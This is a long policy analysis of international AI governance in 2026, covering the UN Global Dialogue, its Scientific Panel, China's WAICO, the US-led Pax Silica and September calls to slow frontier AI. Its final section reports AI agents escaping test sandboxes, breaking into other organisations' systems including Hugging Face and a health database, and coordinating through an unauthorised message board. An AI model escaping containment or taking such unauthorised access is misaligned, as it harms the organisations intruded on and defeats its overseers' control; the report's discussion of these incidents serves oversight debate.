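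This is probably not the whole explanation. It would also have led campaigners and academics from the same regions to put capacity-building first, and a rough calculation suggests that they did not. Half of the 1,500 submissions, or 750, came from the African and Asia-Pacific regions, whose groups have 108 governments. If each government had sent one submission, at least 642 would have come from other respondents in those regions. That is 46% or more of all non-governmental submissions, yet most non-governmental groups put safety first. Respondents in Europe and the Americas could have produced this result alone only if they favoured safety by a wide margin.

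A respondent's priorities probably depend on its role as well as its location. Governments would receive most of the money for capacity-building and take credit for the results, while campaigners spend much of their time documenting harm, some of which governments cause. The submissions from the Global South fit this pattern. The G77's four priorities were permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN. The Global South Alliance wanted red lines, and the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted states to recognise differentiated responsibilities. These are differences of emphasis, though, since many civil society groups also wanted money and the G77 wanted to strengthen regulators, among other institutions.

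Some governments may prefer subjects that place no duties on them, but this does not explain the answers of governments as a whole. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statements by the G77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. A wish for aid cannot explain Japan's omission. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay also delivered the G77's statement, so the omission there reflects what the whole group could accept, not what each member believes. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, also called for rules based on human rights, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

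Finally, governments that worry about frontier models might discuss development at the UN and raise severe risks in the other forums open to them, including the testing network and the summits. This would fit the history of the two agendas, but testing it would require the replies of countries such as Britain and Canada.

Region and role together explain the result best. Most governments represent countries that need infrastructure and trained staff, and unlike campaigners, they would have to provide both, so they have good reason to ask for help. Their choice is weak evidence that they consider frontier safety unimportant, because the form did not offer it as a separate subject.

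### Who came, and what the powers wanted

Attendance counts vary widely. Two days after the opening, Tammsaar spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, an account of a follow-up meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered or followed online, but none of the three sources explains its figures.

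The UN's website also uses 163, which makes it the safest figure for the number of governments that took part. All 193 member states were invited, but about 30 seem to have sent no delegation, so Brookings' statement that all of them sat at the same table seems to overstate attendance. Even so, almost six times as many countries took part as at Bletchley Park.

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. According to Brookings, which describes the American presence as "working level", she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence" of the United States, which is not literally true, though they also describe it as peripheral. The United States had led the UN's first AI resolution two years earlier, so its lower-ranking representation in Geneva was noticeable.

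In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked governments to focus on capacity-building and to treat the UN as the main channel for cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. None of the three defended the 2023 agenda in its original form, although the EU came closest.

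António Guterres combined both agendas in his opening speech. He asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, controls on autonomous weapons and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The three legal scholars concluded from governments' statements that human rights divided the participants. They thought commitments were most likely on access to AI and the ability to govern it. They also found very little in the statements about where governments could prevent AI from threatening peace or security.

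### What the Panel reported and where the co-chairs saw agreement

The Scientific Panel had published its preliminary report a week earlier. The panel's 40 members completed the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The panel's main warning, as the ITU summarised it, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

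This matters to a forum that meets once a year because, according to the Panel, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. If the trend continued, that capacity would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Geneva session and the next one. The Panel also pointed out that policymakers need evidence, but clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

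The Panel's report made no recommendations. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. This left each government free to choose which findings to stress. In its prepared statement, the G77 said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised for years. It mentioned the concentration of computing power and the uneven ability to govern AI, but not the lag in safeguards.

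After the meeting, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The table compares these areas with the Panel's findings. The areas are from *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by ODET, the UN's technology office, and the findings are as reported by Brookings, the ITU and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

| Subject | The Panel's findings | The co-chairs' areas of convergence |
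|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The AI divide concerns the power to influence AI as well as access to it | Countries need capacity and not only access, with sustained investment |
| Rights and children | AI-generated abuse images, sexual deepfakes, and severe mental health harms linked to flattering chatbots | Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life |
| Existing governance | Fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated in companies | No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone |
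| Control of advanced systems | Capabilities are growing faster than safeguards and reliable control | No specific point; opportunities need weighing against risks |

The two accounts match closely on capacity, but none of the co-chairs' four areas covers the Panel's central warning. Most groups of respondents had put safety first, and one session was devoted to safety and interoperability. The co-chairs mention interoperability in their paragraph on cooperation, but they do not use the word "safety" in any of the four paragraphs.

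The co-chairs listed four areas where participants agreed, so the list could omit an important but disputed subject. It is also only the outline of a longer summary. But diplomats tend to quote the outline, and as a mandate for frontier safety work in 2027, nothing in it is as useful as the Bletchley Declaration's promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister, and Rebecca Finlay led the safety session. In September, their *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) called for independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release. It also proposed a common safety baseline that would draw on existing texts, including the Seoul commitments. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay thought scientists and diplomats were working too separately. Presenting a report at a meeting does not oblige anyone to respond to it, and they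 wanted the Panel's evidence to have a formal route into the Dialogue before its next session.

### The dispute over the Panel's independence

On 8 July, two days after the Panel's presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published an article in Tech Policy Press. According to the article's title, as listed in Brookings's sources, the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

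The formal protections are fairly strong. The ITU reports that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and independent review, and that they serve independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN. They come from all five UN regions. The refusal to make recommendations gives governments less reason to pressure them.

These rules protect members from taking orders, but they do less to address the risk that the evidence may come from interested parties. The Panel itself says that developers largely control the test data on their models. Forty independent people can still produce a lopsided report from lopsided data, particularly in three months. Avoiding recommendations doesn't make a report neutral either, because the members still decide which subjects to include and which to put first.

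Other critics made similar complaints without questioning the members' integrity. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting on 8 July, some participants thought the report led with AI's opportunities and said too little about harms in particular settings, and some found its treatment of AI agents misleading. They welcomed its challenge to the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Aneja and Gupta objected that both the report and the Dialogue seldom identified which companies and governments were responsible for the harms they discussed. Leaving out names makes a panel easier for 193 governments to accept, but less useful to regulators deciding where to start.

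### Civil society's verdict

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the meeting a welcome beginning but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that human rights received uneven attention, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. López had already acknowledged some of these absences and attributed them partly to language barriers.

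The coalitions wanted stronger versions of both agendas. They asked governments to build the capabilities of regulators and oversight bodies, and to treat sexual deepfakes and gendered disinformation as safety failures. They proposed bans or moratoria on mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The last of these would fit in a frontier safety framework. They also wanted a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI, which goes well beyond anything the co-chairs recorded.

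Aneja and Gupta were more critical of the capacity agenda. They objected to the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and saw a sign of it in the decision to put the sessions on opportunities and capacity before those on safety and human rights. The order of sessions is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs, but they had a better underlying question, which was whether a country that receives a brittle technology gains more from it than the supplier does. Participants at the 8 July meeting made a related point, suggesting that better training or institutional reform might sometimes solve a problem without AI.

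CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, had asked for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Civil society groups wanted a more formal role. At the follow-up meeting, several groups said they had found no opening to take part and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

### One more session

The Dialogue cannot make anyone act. Chatham House judges that it cannot bind the United States or China, but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and common forms for reporting incidents. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Kenya, for example, a regulator in Peru could then recognise the same fault in the Kenyan report. Nothing agreed in Geneva in July 2026 made this possible,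 but the two governments did gain a common evidence report and a recurring place to raise such problems.

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the Assembly had given the Panel a three-year term but had mandated only one more meeting of the Dialogue. The resolution leaves some room for an extension because, as quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it provides for the Dialogue to meet "initially" in Geneva in 2026 and alongside a UN science forum the following year. Chatham House points out that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Dialogue alone but might give it less attention.

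On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs of the New York session. South Korea signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-hosted the summit at which companies promised to set risk thresholds. Saint Kitts and Nevis is in the Caribbean, and no Caribbean country was at Bletchley Park. The co-chairs will decide how much of the two-day session in May each agenda gets, and the Assembly will have to decide whether to hold a third session.

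## China's cooperation organization and the United States' Pax Silica

The Geneva session took place between two signing ceremonies. On 25 June 2026, in Washington, 35 countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. On 16 July, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese proposal. Developing countries now had offers from the two countries where companies build most frontier models. Both offers were mainly about access to AI, and neither included a role in deciding how developers test or release their models.

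### WAICO from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety group, found the details and timetable vague. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, though it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at that year's summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Brookings notes that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, which made it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

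The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The word "safe" is the only reference to safety in the ministry's summary, and it is ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. One member could take it to mean controlling dangerous models, and another protecting government networks.

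Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out that WAICO is outside the UN system. António Guterres nevertheless attended the ceremony, which gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige while he was still seeking money for his own fund.

The 29 first signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Belarus and Serbia as well as Russia. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Central European think tank, describes all 29 as countries in the Global South, which is not quite right for these three.

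*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That makes 37 signatories, but the Chinese foreign ministry gave a total of 38 in November, so another country probably signed in between.

Governments that sign the agreement still have to ratify or accept it under their own laws. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Beijing Daily (2026) reported. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) Xinhua report, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its diplomats to notify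 China, Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti.

### What China has promised

The most specific promise is 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries, which Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists alongside the launch of WAICO. Split equally among about 150 developing economies, that is about 33 places each. Training 33 people could transform the technology ministry of a small Caribbean country but would make little difference in Indonesia. The content of the courses matters as much as the number of places. An official who learns to build a farming app gains a useful skill, but will not necessarily know how to test whether a foreign chatbot gives dangerous advice.

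China's economic planning agency released two documents at the 2026 conference. One is a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries, much like the library India had launched five months earlier. The other is an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance". At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing tools and expertise. The initiative could help countries without a testing institute, but it is not a WAICO programme.

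The organisation has done little so far. After the July signings, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would continue working to get WAICO running. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, the same priority as in the UN resolution that China led in 2024.

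### Pax Silica and its supply chains

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with six partners: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The State Department coordinates it. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, describes Pax Silica as covering the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI depends on.

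The governments that signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is not binding, want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers. They oppose dumping and overcapacity, and intend to coordinate to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not name China, though these are standard American complaints about it. The signatories also "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not use the word "safety", and the closest it comes is to call trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity.

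India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, on the margins of the New Delhi summit. Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026) reports that it signed a separate statement with the United States on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". Ten more partners joined at the second Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June: five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU joined for secure supplies of silicon, better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business.

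Brookings counts 24 signatories after the summit, including the EU, while ITIF counts 25 by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's total if Taiwan is excluded. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, so it is not a signatory in the usual sense.

The initiative has modest funding. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using a "Pax Fund" that the government had created from money set aside under its semiconductor law. Even if all three were worth the maximum, the total of $150 million would be 5% of what Guterres wants for the UN's fund.

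The money is for a system to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed them through ports. The first trial is with Panama's port and customs authorities. If it works, Panama will handle trusted shipments faster, and the United States will probably find it easier to see where advanced chips are going. This would build useful capacity among customs officers, but AI regulators would gain little from it.

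### The AI Opportunity Partnership

In June, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, more than belong to Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) treats the signings as an expansion of Pax Silica, but a country could sign the statement without joining Pax Silica's supply-chain declaration.

The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They also want to widen access to computing power, help investors fund start-ups abroad, and develop both open and closed models. They will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", the full set of products from chips to applications.

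MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The text is a little more flexible, because a government could argue that compulsory tests make people trust AI and therefore use it more. But a company could more easily quote the declaration against such tests than a regulator could quote it in their favour. The signatories mention no harms from AI, so the declaration offers equally little support to people worried about faulty welfare systems and those worried about loss of control.

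### What a joining country gains and gives up

| | WAICO | Pax Silica and the AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty that governments must ratify or accept | Non-binding texts |
| Signatories | 38 by November 2026 | 25 for the declaration by August 2026; 35 for the AI statement |
| What a country may receive | Training, examples of successful projects, a seat in a new organisation | Investment, chips, computing power and models from trusted suppliers |
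| Likely price | Closer ties to Chinese technology and standards | Less freedom to buy Chinese technology and sell sensitive goods |
| Safety | One of three adjectives in the stated aims | Not mentioned |
| Say over frontier models | None announced | None |

The table's entries for what countries give in return are partly inferred. China's public summary of the WAICO agreement does not mention fees or any duty to buy Chinese products, but a country whose officials train in China on Chinese systems is more likely to choose them later. The American texts are more explicit about what partners should do, which includes working together to enforce policies on sensitive technology. A government that enforced them might have to refuse a cheap Chinese network, but the declaration is not binding, so a government could also sign it and change little.

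Kazakhstan accepted both offers, joining Pax Silica at the June summit and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later. This was sensible for a country that has minerals to sell and wants investment from both sides. It also suggests that weaker states have some bargaining power, at least while neither Washington nor Beijing makes them choose. By contrast, India joined the American scheme and Brazil joined the Chinese one, although Cai and Guan put both countries in their strongest group in the developing world.

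Neither scheme gives its members early access to frontier models, though the American government has arranged it for itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to Brookings, the order does not mention testing directly but at least gives officials time to look for dangers. Pax Silica offers no similar access to members such as Chile and Greece. A WAICO member may one day get a vote in Shanghai, but nothing China has announced would let it inspect an unreleased Chinese model.

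### The hold on Fable 5

The Trump administration's hold on Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed how uncertain access to American AI can be. On 1 July, five days after the Pax Silica summit ended, Brookings fellow Cameron Kerry called the hold an "embargo on Anthropic's latest models" and argued that it had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

Suppose a health ministry plans to build a diagnostic service on an American model and trains its staff to use it. If Washington can stop access at short notice, the ministry needs a second supplier, and a Chinese company will be happy to fill that role. The June executive order had expressly ruled out a compulsory licensing system, so a foreign official relying on that order would have had little reason to expect an embargo. The partners' declaration would not have helped either, because a promise to "endeavor" to provide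 access does not guarantee it.

Anthropic continued the series after the hold, releasing a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. A new release does not give partner governments a right to advance notice of future holds or a say in them.

The episode is awkward for both agendas. Supporters of frontier safety should want a public authority that can stop a dangerous model, and the American government is best placed to stop one built in California. But other countries have to accept its judgement about what is dangerous, and they cannot easily tell a safety decision from a commercial or political one. Agreed grounds for stopping a model, warnings to partner governments and temporary arrangements for hospitals and other essential users would reduce the problem without requiring the United States to release a model it considered unsafe.

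### Open-weight models as capacity-building

A country can avoid some of this uncertainty by using an open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded. Its programmers can fine-tune the model on local data and run it on computers they own or rent, without asking permission for each use.

Running the model on eight GPUs all year would cost about 7 million rupees, or roughly $78,000, at India's subsidised price of just under 100 rupees an hour for each GPU. A country paying ordinary commercial rates would need at least twice that, and the largest models may require more chips. A hospital network or university could still afford it without a national data centre, though skilled staff may be harder to find than the money.

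China has made open-source AI models part of its diplomacy. At the 2026 conference, a Chinese official promised to provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links the improving quality of Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, to Beijing's wish to set the rules for AI. Countries that already use Chinese models have more reason to listen to China when it proposes rules.

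The policy also suits China's circumstances. Cai and Guan, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Including state funding narrows the gap, but Chinese companies still have less private money for expensive closed services abroad. They also have trouble getting enough computing power. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, found that these limits were real but that China's AI industry was adapting to them. Publishing a model shifts much of the cost of running it to the user.

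Developers outside the richest regions are taking part in open software. Cai and Guan report that contributions to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, from outside the United States and Europe have overtaken Europe's and come close to America's. This figure includes contributions from China and India and covers all sorts of AI projects, so it doesn't measure how many people in Kenya or Peru use Chinese models. Cai and Guan also acknowledge that these contributions have not changed who controls frontier models and chips.

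### The safety of a model nobody can recall

Open weights make independent testing easier. A regulator in Nairobi can download a model and try thousands of questions in Swahili without asking the developer, and a university can check the results on the same version. The safety institutes' ten-language test covered only Western open-weight models, so countries that adopt a Chinese model cannot assume the results apply to it.

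The same openness makes faults harder to correct. If testers find that a model helps people make a weapon, the developer of a closed model can change it for everyone, while the developer of an open one can publish a better version but the old copies remain. Users can also remove safeguards deliberately, or weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to a new task. A ministry that adapts a model takes on part of the developer's job and should test it again before putting it in clinics.

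The developers' own safety promises help only to a limited extent. Moonshot AI did not sign the Seoul commitments, and several Chinese and Western developers that did sign were late with the safety frameworks they had promised.

For most uses, a country can follow the Scientific Panel's advice and choose a smaller model. Frontier safety becomes more important if developers publish models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks. One country's decision to download such a model adds little danger when everyone else can already download it. The danger comes mainly from the developer's decision to publish, which neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has a procedure for influencing.

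### Display or delivery

Both schemes may well be mainly for show. Bean records complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership makes little sense without Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best placed of the small-group arrangements. WAICO had 38 founding members by November but was not yet fully running. Cai and Guan's test of real inclusion, which applies to both schemes, is whether developing countries become able to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build data sets and obtain computing power.

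By that standard, neither scheme had delivered much by late 2026. China's training places could help with the first three of the four needs, depending on what the courses teach. The American partnership could help with computing power, if companies invest where returns are low. The Panama trial had identified funding and a clear task, which puts it ahead of most of the other promises, though it does not directly meet any of the four needs.

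Those are poor grounds for dismissing the schemes. WAICO is only a few months old, and the World Bank also began lending only some time after governments signed its articles. A treaty organisation with a permanent office can also outlast the politicians who created it, whereas a future American president could easily abandon Pax Silica. Even as display, the schemes take up ministers' and diplomats' limited time. Two rival invitations to discuss investment, chips and training leave them less time to discuss what happens when a frontier model fails.

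## September 2026: calls to slow frontier AI reach the United Nations

In July 2026, the month 29 countries signed the agreement on China's new organisation, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. By late September, frontier safety was back at the top of the international agenda. Three AI executives briefed the UN Security Council, and 22 leaders called for control of frontier models. That same week, countries that do not build such models said what they wanted in return.

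### The July incident

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, in its investigation, counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or more than two a minute.

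OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Anthropic reported four occasions on which its Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems during similar tests. On 23 September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier developer, so the incident supports the argument that countries can be exposed to these models without building any.

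As the General Assembly opened, the Scientific Panel published a brief on AI agents and misalignment, which occurs when a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises the Panel's account of a July incident in which a swarm of agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Panel's warnings in Geneva had been general, but diplomats now had a recent case in which the developer and victim were known.

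The breach fell far short of the permanent loss of control that the most worried researchers describe. But after July it was harder to call the dangers raised at the Bletchley Park summit hypothetical, as the summit's critics had.

### Developers call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow frontier AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help fill in the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Until then, AI companies had tended to ask for quick government action that would not slow them down.

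For pacing to change anything, developers would have to agree on the missing details: what to slow (training, release or use inside the company), who would check, and what would allow them to speed up again. Without such terms, a company can support a slowdown and wait for its rivals to start. The Future of Life Institute had already found that some developers' promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

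Some powerful people opposed the idea altogether. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from it and said every AI company has to make sure its own technology is safe. President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the developers' warnings seriously, naming runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. Reporters asked him about holding a summit on the subject during the General Assembly's high-level week, when most world leaders come to New York. He said there was no time to prepare one, though a summit would make sense "at the right moment" and would need everybody on board. In the meantime, he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to take the first steps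 by contacting each other, exchanging information and agreeing on some common guard rails.

### Four briefers at the Security Council

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to convene a meeting on frontier AI on the 23rd. The Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Because the Council deals with peace and security, France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

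A year earlier, the Council had held a wider debate on AI, in which speakers discussed its value for development as well as its misuse in war, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

France invited four people to brief the members. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, spoke first and Altman second. Amodei and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, were due to follow by video link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

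| Briefer | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and licensing of frontier AI |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents |
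| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces (records of what an agent did) and wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted more openness about incidents. This is probably the easiest request to grant, because a developer can report an accident without delaying its next model. A shared warning after OpenAI's May incident might also have left other companies better prepared in July. But reports come after the damage, whereas a licence would require a developer to satisfy a regulator beforehand.

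Neither Altman nor Amodei seems to have asked the Council for a slowdown, although both had supported pacing that month. Altman did say companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe and under control. He also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

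Bengio was less willing to wait for governments. He blamed the race on the companies' choices and said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." A company that slows alone may lose its lead. Those that backed pacing could reduce that risk by slowing together, though Meta had refused and no Chinese developer was among the briefers. Bengio's argument is therefore strong against companies that use their rivals as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a voluntary slowdown would hold.

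Three of the four briefers ran American AI companies, and nobody briefed the Council on behalf of countries that depend on foreign models. France could defend the choice because the executives knew the technology and Hugging Face had been the victim in July. Delangue came closest to speaking for those countries when he warned of an "asymmetry" that favours a handful of companies and countries. He also objected to science-fiction imagery and to basing decisions on fear. His remedy was more open-source AI, which would help his own business because it hosts open models.

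Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had asked governments to band together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. The companies' chief executives did appear in September, but before a body with 15 members, whereas 163 delegations had gathered in Geneva two months earlier.

### How Washington, Beijing and others replied

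Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He had already rejected global governance in February, in New Delhi, so the July incident had not changed the American position. He objected to other governments having a say, which left room for the United States to make its own arrangements with its companies.

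China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance. That call fits both the capacity-building and frontier safety agendas, and China gives up little by making it while the United States is certain to block a binding text. A better test of China's position would be whether it let foreign experts examine a Chinese model before release.

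The other permanent members divided along different lines. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules under the UN and create a global mechanism for AI governance. He also said that capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, which is close to a definition of pacing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must ensure AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that people will get AI's full benefits only with safeguards. Russia's deputy ambassador supported human control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls, a position closer to that of the United States than to that of France.

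The meeting was a briefing, and the Council apparently took no decision. Oweke did not expect the UN to make any material changes in the short run. States will next have a chance to strengthen the Panel and the Global Dialogue when they review them in 2027 or 2028. He pointed out, though, that any member state can introduce a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, as the United States and China both did in 2024. No state can veto an Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding.

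Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested a narrower role for the UN. National governments would handle what they can, and the UN would concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Small countries would then not each have to build their own monitoring system. All four briefers had asked for something similar.

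### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three demands:

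1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to the models.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every part of the world can draw on scientific expertise and reliable testing.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

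The second demand includes the kind of capacity-building that matters most for safety, which is the ability to have a model tested. The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. A government in Africa or the Caribbean could therefore use the text to ask for evaluators and training. The leaders offered no funding, so that government would have to find the money elsewhere.

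Their first demand is weaker than it looks because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise to pass laws. Testing is "mandatory" only if someone can punish a company for skipping it. The third demand contains the most ambitious idea, which is that governments would meet when a model crossed an agreed threshold. At Seoul in 2024, developers had promised to set thresholds and decide for themselves how to respond. The leaders did not say what the governments could do once they met, and they promised only to "explore" the institution.

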